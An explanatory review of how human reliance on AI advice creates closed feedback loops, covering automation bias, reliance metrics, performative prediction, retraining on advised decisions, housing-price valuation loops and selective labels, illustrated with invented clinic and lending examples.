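# Closed feedback loops in AI-assisted decisions: how reliance on model outputs can lead people away from their goals

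## How reliance on AI advice closes a loop

People now use the output of AI systems when they diagnose patients, grant loans, hire staff and send out police patrols. A person considers a model's estimate and makes a decision, which often feeds back into the process. The decision may become training data for the next version of the model, change the outcomes that people can later observe, or shape what the same person expects the next time they consult the model. This is called a closed feedback loop. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, which calls a system open-loop if signals pass through it in only one direction and closed-loop if its output re-enters one of its parts as an input.

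Closed loops are common, and engineers build many of them on purpose. Researchers on AI-assisted decisions are concerned with loops in which nothing independent of the model and its users ever checks the results. A mistake can then feed back through the loop and persist or grow, while the available measures of performance may improve.

### A clinic that trains a model on its own diagnoses

An invented clinic sees 1,000 breathless patients a year, 100 with heart failure and the rest with asthma. Without AI, the doctors recognise 80 of the 100 heart failure cases and record the other 20, which are atypical, as asthma. The clinic then buys a diagnostic model, which the vendor trains on the doctors' recorded diagnoses. These diagnoses are a proxy label, a recorded value that stands in for what one actually wants to predict. The vendor has no list of who actually had heart failure, so the model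 can only learn to predict what these doctors would write.

Suppose the model flags 70 patients, all among the 80 the doctors would have caught. It misses the 20 patients recorded as asthmatic. It also misses 10 with unusual symptoms, because the data included too few patients like them.

Now the doctors start to see the model's advice. For 990 patients, it matches what they would have written without it. For the other 10, the doctor's own first answer is right and the model's suggestion is wrong. If the doctors accept the suggestion in half of those cases, they record 75 cases of heart failure instead of 80. At the end of the year, the vendor retrains the model, fitting a new version to the new records, which cover a slightly narrower range of heart failure cases. If the new version misses a few more of the rare presentations, and the doctors accept some of those errors too, the number of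 recorded cases falls again.

In the year after the doctors start seeing the model's advice, the share of heart-failure patients with a correct diagnosis falls from 80 to 75 per cent. The clinic's own figures would still look encouraging, because the share of all patients for whom the model's output matches the records rises from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent.

The ground truth is the patient's real condition, established independently of the model and the doctors it advised. An ultrasound scan of the heart before the diagnosis would supply it. So would a follow-up visit, if somebody then corrected the record, or a specialist who reread a sample of cases without seeing the advice or the first diagnosis. That sample has to include patients for whom the doctor's diagnosis and the model's output were both asthma. A clinic that orders scans only when the doctor suspects heart failure or the model flags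 it will never find the original 20 errors, because neither happened in those cases. Without the ground truth, those 20 errors recur every year along with the 5 new ones, and in the records they all look like correct diagnoses of asthma.

Drift here means this movement of decisions away from the intended outcome over repeated rounds of use. The word has a different meaning in machine learning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of predictions that alter their own surroundings, defines concept drift as any change over time in the process that generates the data. An ageing population, for example, causes concept drift in a hospital's data even if no doctor's judgement has got worse. In the invented clinic, by contrast, the patients are the same every year but fewer diagnoses are correct.

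Agreement between doctors and model cannot measure drift because both sides of the comparison can move together. The same 99.5 per cent would appear if the model flagged 95 of the 100 heart-failure patients and the doctors recorded those 95 and 5 other people by mistake. Nor does agreement count for much as a second opinion, since the model's view derives from the doctors' earlier diagnoses. (Treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same information is called correlation neglect.)

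### Three return paths

In the clinic, decisions feed back through the training data. Decisions can also feed back by changing which outcomes occur or which are recorded, and this can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient will very probably die, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction whether or not it was right. In the other, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital arranges extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. That prediction looks wrong because it helped the hospital prevent the readmission. Prediction that changes the outcomes it is meant to predict is called performative prediction. In other settings, the decision doesn't change the outcome but determines whether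 it is recorded. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, a problem known as selective labels.

The remaining way the loop can close is through the user's own judgment. A doctor who has read a thousand of the model's suggestions picks up a sense of which patients "look like" heart failure, and applies it to the next patient before seeing the model's output. This can happen even if the vendor never updates the model after its first day in use.

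*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the user path and the training-data path work together in recommender systems, the software that picks videos, products or routes for people. Users' choices supply the training data, and the trained system influences what users choose next. According to the paper, evidence on the whole cycle is scarce because datasets typically record users' choices without the recommendations they had just seen, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems.

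One way to see the user path in an experiment is to collect people's answers before they get any advice and check whether those first answers shift from case to case. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) did this with 46 people who sorted fictitious patients into cold, influenza and dengue fever, with help from a model trained on either balanced data or data overloaded with dengue. Comparing first answers across cases distinguishes people who defer to the advice in front of them from people who have absorbed the model's tendencies. The researchers added the analysis over successive cases after registering their study plan, and the sample is small, so the design is more useful here than its estimates.

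Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide feedback loops more finely in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They represent automated decision-making as a chain of blocks. The system samples a person from the population, measurement turns the person's real characteristics into features such as a credit score, a model predicts an outcome from those features, and a decision follows. They classify loops by which block the decision can alter, and the resulting five types cover the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed.

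| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next time | Non-native speakers get poor results from a voice assistant and stop using it |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | The data for training or testing the model | A hiring system gathers data on skills only from people who were hired |
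| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes the borrower more likely to default |

The ML model loop is the training-data path. In Pagan and colleagues' examples, the decision determines whether a case enters the dataset. The clinic is a purer instance because the decision itself becomes the label. In the sampling, individual, feature and outcome loops, a decision changes what happens or what is recorded in different ways. None of the five loops runs through the decision-maker's beliefs. The individual loop comes close in a recommender system, where the person whose opinion shifts is also the one who clicks, but in the clinic the doctor and the patient are different people. Pagan and colleagues made the classification for automated pipelines, and applying it to advice for a human decision-maker requires adding the user path.

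### When a loop corrects errors

Pagan and colleagues also simulated the loops on an imaginary video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The model predicts each user's interest in one video from past clicks, recommends the video if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and is retrained after every round.

In their feature loop, the model starts with a click history that understates one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 50,000 steps, the resulting error has disappeared. In their outcome loop, the model starts without such an error, but a recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20 per cent and the absence of one lowers it by the same amount. After about 10,000 steps, the predictions have settled roughly 0.2 above the true interest of one group and 0.2 below that of the other. Retraining fitted the model to the new clicks in both runs. In the feature loop, those clicks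 accurately reflected what users liked, but in the outcome loop the recommendations had already altered them, so the model learned to predict behaviour that it had helped to produce.

These are simulations with convenient assumptions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real loops go one way or the other. They do show that a loop is not in itself a defect, and that it can settle at a bad stable point, meaning a level that further rounds no longer change. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and one group shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed at that size.

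In the ML model loop, the platform recorded a user's interest in a video only if it had recommended that video, so the model soon predicted well for the keener group and poorly for the other. Its predictions for the second group eventually improved because noise in the click histories occasionally led to recommendations for people who would not normally have received them. Correcting the model required a few cases in which the system acted against its own predictions and recorded what happened. The clinic's equivalent is a heart scan for some patients whom everyone believes to have asthma.

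Even without scans, the clinic's model might correct some mistakes. If one tired doctor misreads a patient whom colleagues would have diagnosed correctly, fitting the model tends to average out the mistake, and the model's advice can prevent the next one. But if all the doctors make the same error, nothing in the data can correct it.

### Automation bias

The clinic example assumed that doctors who were right would give way to a wrong suggestion half the time. The idea that trained people behave like this comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began studying automation bias. With colleagues, they had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios. *Automation Bias*, their paper on the experiment, defined the bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement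 for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid without checking other information or despite contrary information.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, measured how often people missed events that a computer aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position, with 100 events to respond to. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the students without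 it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. Advice can raise average performance while creating new errors in the same people, and a total score shows only the improvement. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was really 94, so blind faith does not explain the errors. These were students at a desktop simulator, but Skitka reports that the bias also appeared among pilots flying in pairs, and in a second student experiment two-person crews made about as many of both kinds of error as people working alone.

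The causes of automation bias are less settled. Related research examined complacency, the failure to monitor a machine properly when other tasks compete for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) noted that researchers had treated the two separately, and proposed a single account based on attention. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report that researchers still disagree on whether the two are distinct; their review uses the terms interchangeably. They list mental workload and the difficulty of verifying the advice among the contributing factors. A highly accurate system can also make the bias worse, since users who see few failures stop looking for them. In the clinic, rising agreement with the system would then be mistaken for rising accuracy.

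In a loop, the two errors can also affect later advice, which did not happen with Skitka's students. When a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, or fails to look because no alert appeared, the resulting diagnosis goes into the file as the doctor's own judgement, and the next model is trained on it.

### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

The danger is better measured by how much the doctors rely on the model than by how far they say they trust it, because their decisions are what enter the training data. Trust, in a definition by Lee and See that Romeo and Conti adopt, is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a decision follows the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points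 out that someone may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes may still matter to the user path, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion.

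Reliance can be good or bad. To tell which, experimenters usually ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and ask again. When only the first answer or only the advice is right, there are four possible outcomes. Their labels follow a 2023 scheme by Schemmer and co-workers, as von Felten and colleagues present it.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
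| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |

Two ratios summarise the table, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person ends up right after starting with a right answer and getting wrong advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which a person ends up right after starting with a wrong answer and getting right advice. Both would equal 1 for an ideal user. In the invented clinic, RSR is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. RAIR is undefined because the model learned from the doctors' own records and is never right about a patient when they are wrong. Its advice could therefore make their final answers worse but never better, and a survey of their trust in the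 model would not have shown this.

Every row of the table requires knowing the correct diagnosis. Without it, an observer can see only whether a doctor kept an answer or switched, not whether keeping it showed good judgment or stubbornness, or whether switching corrected the diagnosis or made it wrong. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of two popular statistics, the rate at which people agree with the AI and the rate at which they switch to its answer.

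Studies also differ in what they count as overreliance. Ten of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older method, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. Ten use the newer scheme in the table, which leaves out cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice, because those cases can't show whether the advice had any influence. The clinic's model is wrong about 30 patients, and the doctors end up wrong about 25 of them, so the older method gives an overreliance rate of 83 per cent. The newer scheme includes only the 10 patients whom the doctors had first diagnosed correctly, and gives a rate of 50 per cent.

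Neither method was designed for repeated use, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom tracked how reliance changes over time. In a loop, the newer method has fewer disagreements to score as the doctors' first impressions come to resemble the model's suggestions, and it will never detect overreliance in a doctor who has fully adopted the model's errors.

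## Models of AI systems retrained on the decisions they influenced

The decline in the invented clinic depended on guesses about how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion and how much accuracy each new model loses when it learns from their records. Researchers who study retraining turn such guesses into explicit assumptions and calculate what happens over repeated rounds. Their results range from steady improvement to models whose outputs bear no relation to the truth. The results differ mostly because the researchers make different assumptions about how strongly the model affects the data.

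### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the textbook machine learning assumption that data come from a fixed source, unaffected by the model's predictions. In its framework, the distribution of data depends on which model is in use. For example, a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default collects different repayment records from a bank that predicts a lower risk and charges less.

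A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that resulted from its use returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error, with each model judged on the data that would result from its own use. The paper's example of a biased coin shows that stable and optimal models can differ.

The coin's chance of heads depends partly on a fixed bias, μ, and partly on the model's prediction, whose influence has strength ε. A feature X equals +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, where θ is the number it learns, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time without the prediction's influence. A model trained on those tosses predicts 70 per cent, which raises the real frequency to 74 per cent. Retraining raises the prediction to 74 per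 cent and the frequency to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, both approach 75 per cent, the stable point, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts heads with 83 per cent probability when the real frequency is 77 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. A lender could reduce its error in the same way by charging doubtful borrowers so much that they almost certainly default. "Optimal" here refers to prediction error, and neither definition depends on whether the outcomes are good for anyone.

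Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data are not too sensitive to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, the formula that scores errors, can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2. They also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low.

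If outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast would behave like this if every driver avoided the roads it marked as busy.

The convergence result therefore depends on the data responding only mildly to the model. It also assumes that the same model leads to the same data whenever it is deployed, which excludes the user path.

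### When the labels are advised decisions

A bank's repayment records at least show what borrowers did. In the clinic, the patient's condition stays the same and only the recorded diagnosis changes. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts performative prediction to this case. In its model, a firm deploys an ML system, experts make decisions with the system's advice, and the firm trains the next system on those decisions because establishing the ground truth would cost too much. Every case has a fixed correct answer, but the firm can't observe how close the decisions come to it.

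The theory centres on the collaborative characteristic function, which maps a model's quality to the average quality of the decisions people make with its advice. Quality here means closeness to the ground truth. On a graph with model quality on the horizontal axis and decision quality on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the 45-degree line. People's decisions are better on average than the model's advice where the function's curve lies above this line, and worse where it lies below.

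Sühr and colleagues assume that the firm learns its labels perfectly, so each new model is exactly as good as the previous round's decisions. A reader can trace the rounds by starting at the first model's quality, going up to the curve to find the quality of the advised decisions, moving across to the 45-degree line to find the next model's quality, and repeating. The process stops where the curve meets the line.

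Suppose that people end up right in 90 per cent of the cases where the advice is right and in 20 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. If the model is right in a share *u* of cases, the share of correct decisions is then

0.9*u* + 0.2(1 − *u*) = 0.2 + 0.7*u*.

Suppose the firm starts with a model that was trained on carefully checked cases and is right 90 per cent of the time. Decisions made with its help are right 83 per cent of the time. The next model copies those decisions, and the decisions made with its help are right 78 per cent of the time. The figure drops to 75 per cent in the next round and 72 in the one after. Accuracy continues to fall towards 67 per cent, the value at which *u* = 0.2 + 0.7*u*. In every round after the first, the firm finds that its new model matches its training labels perfectly.

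Suppose also that the same people would be right 75 per cent of the time without advice. A trial in the first round would show a clear benefit, with 83 per cent of decisions correct with advice and 75 per cent without. By the third round, the accuracy of advised decisions would have fallen just below the unaided level, and it would keep falling.

With these constant rates, the quality of the first model does not affect the final level. If a firm began with a model that was right only 40 per cent of the time, quality would rise to 48 per cent, then 54, and eventually to the same 67. The final level depends on how often people correct a wrong suggestion (20 per cent here) and how often they change a right one to a wrong one (10 per cent). It equals the first rate divided by the sum of the two, or 0.2/0.3. If people learned to correct 40 per cent of the wrong suggestions, it would rise to 80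 per cent.

Sühr and colleagues prove that if advised decisions are at least as good as the model's advice for every model and every case, quality never falls from one round to the next (collaborative improvement). They also prove that quality never rises if advised decisions are never better than the advice (collaborative harm). In both cases, quality eventually reaches a stable point. It has upper and lower limits, and the theory assumes a smallest change that the firm would notice, so quality can move in one direction only a finite number of times.

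A real curve may lie above the line in some places and below it in others. There can then be several stable points, and which one the firm reaches depends on the starting model. For example, a curve might meet the line at 60, 80 and 95 per cent and cross it steeply at 80. The firm would end up at 95 per cent if its first model were slightly better than 80 per cent, and at 60 if it were slightly worse. The firm couldn't tell from its own figures which had happened, because the model matches the decisions at both points.

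The assumption of perfect learning changes the outcome in the invented clinic. Its doctors found 80 of 100 heart failure cases unaided but recorded 75 with a model that found 70. If the vendor's second model learned perfectly from those records, it would find 75. The doctors, still accepting half of its wrong suggestions, would then record 77.5 on average, and further retraining would bring them back to 80. But the vendor's first model lost 10 cases when it learned from the doctors' records. If every retraining loses another 10, the doctors record 75, then 72.5, then 71.25, and the loop settles with the model finding 60 cases and the doctors recording 70. Sühr and colleagues treat imperfect learning as a tilt of the 45-degree line, and note that it can turn improvement into harm when the model loses more in training than people add.

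Both versions require the doctors' unaided skill to stay at 80, because the theory uses the same curve in every round. If the doctors' own first impressions came to resemble the model's, the curve itself would move down.

### The knapsack experiment

Estimating such a curve requires a task with a known correct answer. Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem, in which people are given 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. People find this hard, but a computer can calculate the best solution exactly. The researchers scored each solution by dividing its value by the best possible value.

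Of the participants recruited in the UK, 1,408 completed the study and 1,289 remained in the analysis. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. A control group got no advice. The others got advice from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from about 72 to 92 per cent of the optimum.

People who received the weakest advice, worth about 72 per cent of the optimum, submitted solutions worth 89.4 per cent. Those who received the strongest advice, worth 92 per cent, reached 92.6 per cent. The control group reached 90.9 per cent, so the weakest advice may have made decisions slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The best model's advice was 20 percentage points better than the worst model's, but the decisions people made with it were only about 3 points better.

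A straight line between those two results gives a rough estimate of how the loop would run. A firm that started with the 72 per cent model would collect decisions at 89.4 per cent. Its next model, trained on those decisions, would have the same quality, and people using it would make decisions at about 92.2 per cent. The following round would reach 92.6 per cent, and later rounds would level off just under 93. Using all six measured points, Sühr and colleagues put the stable point at around 92 per cent. At that level, people improved on the advice by half a percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

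This curve is much flatter than the invented 0.2 + 0.7*u*, and the task helps to explain why. Participants were good at packing knapsacks without help, and the screen showed the values of their own solution and the model's side by side, so they could see which was better. A doctor making a diagnosis has no such display. Even with this display, participants sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's. If they had always submitted the better of the two, the curve and its stable point would have been higher. Among people without advice, average scores stayed between 88.6 and 90 per cent whatever the bonus for better results.

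Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of running a loop, because training each model on the previous group's decisions would have required a series of separate experiments. They checked afterwards that models trained on the participants' own solutions covered a similar range of quality. But they acknowledge that two models of equal quality can make different mistakes, and that people may react differently to them.

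This is probably the main weakness of the estimate. A model trained on people's solutions would tend to repeat the mistakes people already make, which are presumably the hardest for them to spot. Sühr and colleagues still describe the work as a first proof of concept in the latest version they have posted, from October 2024.

### House prices and the strength of the loop

The slope of the curve depends on how closely people follow the model. In an example Khritankov introduced in 2021, a model estimates what homes are worth, buyers and sellers take its estimates into account, and the resulting sales become its training data. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov also use house prices in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024), and attribute the strength of the loop to how much people use the predictions and how closely they adhere to them.

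Suppose buyers would pay $300,000 for a home and the model estimates $330,000. If the parties move halfway towards the estimate, the home sells for $315,000. The model's measured error is then $15,000, although its true error is $30,000. If they follow the estimate completely, the measured error is zero.

Veprikov and colleagues represent each round of training and use as a transformation of the whole data distribution, and they track the measured errors, which are the gaps between recorded values and predictions. Their main theorem assumes that the distribution of these errors stays beneath an envelope that changes from round to round. If the envelope narrows without limit, the measured errors shrink to zero, which they identify with a positive feedback loop. If it flattens without limit, the errors spread out ever more widely. Someone has to observe the errors over several rounds to learn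 which way a given system is going. Their experiments on two synthetic datasets agreed with the theory.

In that account, adherence is set outside the model. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, let it change in response to the published accuracy figures. They modelled their market on Zillow, an American property website that displays an automated valuation, the Zestimate, with a range indicating its likely error. Zillow once bought homes too, but the platform in their model only publishes estimates.

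Each seller forms a valuation by giving weight α to the published estimate and 1 − α to a private judgement. The weight α is the seller's reliance, and it depends on which source appears more accurate:

α = (private error)² / [(private error)² + (measured error of the estimate)²].

The platform measures its error by comparing estimates with sale prices. Since reliance pulls sale prices towards the estimates, the measured error shrinks to about 1 − α times its original size. Sellers see the smaller figure and rely on the estimate more, which shrinks the measured error again.

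The table shows two of Malik and Manzoor's cases, worked out for homes worth about $1 million, where sellers' private judgements are typically off by $10,000.

| | Less accurate estimate: reliance | Less accurate estimate: measured error | More accurate estimate: reliance | More accurate estimate: measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,100 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,400 |
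| Round 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 | 0.53 | $6,700 |
| Round 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 | 0.69 | $4,300 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1.00 | $0 |

The true error hardly changes in either case. (Malik and Manzoor state that reliance raises it slightly. Expanding the preceding line of their algebra gives a slight decrease instead, but the term is tiny when there are many comparable sales, and the main result does not depend on it.) The more accurate estimate leads to the more complete failure, because people rely on it enough at the start for the loop to continue until they rely on it fully. Every home then sells for the published figure, and sale prices no longer show what buyers would otherwise have paid.

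A market can normally correct people's mistakes because they differ from person to person. In Malik and Manzoor's example, people's first valuations of a painting worth $100 are spread over $20 either side, and discussion and bargaining bring the price to within $4 of that value. If everyone gives half weight to a model's estimate of $110, their valuations move closer together but centre on $105. Bargaining can't remove this error because everyone shares it.

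Malik and Manzoor used Zillow data to test the two links in the loop. When an update to the algorithm raised a home's Zestimate by $10,000, its expected sale price rose by about $1,500, which means an average reliance of 15 per cent. When a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. These results show that both links exist, but the researchers say they do not confirm the model's long-run predictions. Under the model's formula, reliance could stay at 15 per cent if the estimate's measured error before publication were about 2.8 times the sellers' private error. It would then climb to full reliance only if a shock pushed it above 85 per cent.

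The climb occurs only if sellers accept the published error as accurate and the platform does not correct it. According to Malik and Manzoor, sellers who understood the loop would weaken it but not eliminate it.

### How much independent information a loop needs

Full reliance is destructive because nothing independent of the model reaches the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which some part of the outcome, called the stable signal, never depends on the model. The paper's example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends on the video's quality and on how prominently the platform displays it.

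In the simplest version, the average outcome is α*f*\* + β*f*, where *f*\* is the stable signal, *f* is the deployed model's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of their influence. (This α is unrelated to Malik and Manzoor's reliance.) Retraining gives

new prediction = (α*f*\* + β*f*) / (1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developer can choose. With α = 1, β = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions starting from zero go to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 times the signal and grow without limit. With δ = 1, they converge to twice the signal. The penalty makes retraining settle even though the model influences the outcome more than quality does.

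The predictions in that example are twice as large as they should be, but they still rank the videos correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the model influences some videos more than others. For example, if two videos have quality 1.0 and 0.8, and β is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, then without a penalty the predictions settle at 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the worse video is ranked higher.

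Hardt also shows that a developer can calculate β from three successive versions of a model by comparing the size of the second change with the size of the first. This would let the developer measure its own feedback loop, provided that nothing else in the environment changed between versions. The calculation would not reveal the ground truth, because the stable signal is only whatever the model does not affect. In the clinic, that signal is the doctors' unaided judgement, which misses 20 cases.

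Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask how much independent data is needed to keep a model's bias within limits. They consider a model that tags photographs on the internet. In each round, people tag *m* new photographs by hand, the current model tags another *k*, and the developer retrains the model on all the tagged photographs collected so far. They track a chosen bias, such as the share of female doctors tagged as nurses, and compare it with the bias in the original human tags.

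Their bound uses a property they call uniform faithfulness. A training method is faithful to within δ if the bias of its models never differs from the bias of their training data by more than δ on average. (Here δ is an error, with no connection to Hardt's penalty.) The expected bias can then never move further from the original human level than

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*,

however many rounds pass. If people tag 1,000 photographs in each round, the model tags 4,000, and δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 2 × 5,000/1,000 = 10 points. If people tag only 100 of the 5,000, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

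A model can be accurate and still skew the dataset it is retrained on. Suppose that 67 per cent of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always picks the more likely tag will tag them all as nurses and be right 67 per cent of the time. If it tags as many new photographs as the dataset already holds, and these are added to the dataset, the share of nurse tags rises to 83 per cent. A model that assigns the nurse tag at random to two-thirds of the photographs keeps the share at 67 per cent, but it is right only 56 per cent of the time. In experiments, Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback greatly increased gender bias in a task of labelling the activities and roles in images, while an image classification task stayed stable. Language models also stayed more stable when they sampled their answers than when they searched for the most likely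 ones.

The bound depends on faithfulness and on a steady supply of human labels that the model has not influenced. An advised decision does not clearly count as either a human label or a model label, because a doctor who has seen the suggestion combines her own judgement with the model's. If the clinic shows advice in every case, *m* is zero and the bound disappears. But the earlier calculation for the clinic still settled at 70 recorded cases out of 100, because the doctors kept contributing their own judgements.

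## Models of decisions that change the outcomes on record

In the invented clinic, the doctors wrote the labels, so their mistakes entered the training data. Records of outcomes such as loan repayments and deaths don't depend on anyone's opinion, but decisions affect which outcomes occur and which are recorded. A model trained on these records can therefore go wrong even if every entry is correct.

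### A lender that cannot see its mistakes

A hypothetical lender gets 2,000 applications a year, half from people with long credit histories and half from newcomers to the country. In both groups, 90 per cent would repay. The lender's model correctly predicts 90 per cent for the first group but only 70 per cent for the newcomers, because its original data included only a few newcomers and several of them happened to default. Loan officers approve everyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 80 per cent.

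The lender makes 1,000 loans and 900 borrowers repay, as the model predicted. Because it lent nothing to the newcomers, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, and the next round of training data doesn't include them. The model therefore keeps its estimate of their repayment rate at 70 per cent. Each year, 900 people who would have repaid go without a loan, while the model's predictions match the repayments the lender records.

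The lender would discover and correct the opposite mistake. If 70 per cent of newcomers repaid and the model predicted 90, the lender would approve them all, lose money on 300 loans and retrain the model on the defaults. Selective labels therefore give the lender evidence of errors that lead to loans, but not of errors that lead to refusals.

All this depends on the officers following the model's advice. If they approved 50 newcomers at random despite the advice, about 45 would repay, giving the next model evidence that the estimate was too low. If they approved the 50 who looked most promising, perhaps 49 would repay, and the next model might overestimate the rest. Ignoring the model would not help if the officers also underestimated newcomers' chances of repaying. Because human judgment can cause the same problem, it predates AI. A judge who decides on bail, for example, learns whether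 defendants would reoffend only if they are released.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

The bail example appears in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026), which adds missing outcomes to the theory of performative prediction. In its setting, a decision-maker sees every applicant's characteristics, accepts those whose score reaches a fixed threshold, observes outcomes only for those accepted, and retrains the model. The paper examines whether the model still approaches the stable point it would reach if all outcomes were visible.

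The proof that it may not do so uses a population in which everyone repays. A single characteristic, *x*, equals −1 for 90 per cent of applicants and +1 for the other 10 per cent. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)), where θ must be between 0 and a maximum, *B*. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 50 per cent, which means that θ*x* is at least 0. The model does not affect the applicants.

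At θ = 0, the model predicts 50 per cent for everyone. A higher θ raises the prediction for the small group and lowers it for the large one. If the lender could see all the outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, because better predictions for one applicant in ten would not make up for worse predictions for the other nine. But if its first model has a θ even slightly above 0, the lender rejects the large group and sees outcomes only for the small one, all of whom repay. Retraining then raises θ to its maximum. With *B* = 5, the new model gives the small group a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and the large group 0.7 per cent. The error in θ is as large as the permitted range allows, and that range can be arbitrarily wide.

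This is a worst case, with a model too crude to predict that everybody will repay because it lacks even a constant term. The proof rules out a general guarantee for retraining on accepted cases, but it does not show how far a typical lender would go wrong. The result also depends on the starting point, since a lender that began with θ at exactly 0 would accept everyone and stay there.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a correction that uses the characteristics of rejected applicants, which the lender still knows. For each of these applicants, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment, then trains the model to reduce an upper limit on the error that holds for any probability in that range. The lender can narrow the range by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. For example, if accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 70 per cent of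 the time, and the rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per point of score, then people with a score of 50 repay between 60 and 80 per cent of the time.

The paper proves that the model then stays within a limited distance of the stable point if retraining with all the labels would converge, but it does not prove that the model settles. This maximum distance shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the ranges.

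In the population where everyone repays, a lender that knew nothing about the large group would have to use the full range of possible repayment rates for it, from 0 to 100 per cent. The formula then gives θ = 0.105 instead of *B*, and predictions of 53 per cent for the small group and 47 for the large one. That is close to the right θ, but the large group is still just below the threshold and gets no loans. If the lender knew from another source that at least 80 per cent of the large group would repay, the method would return θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

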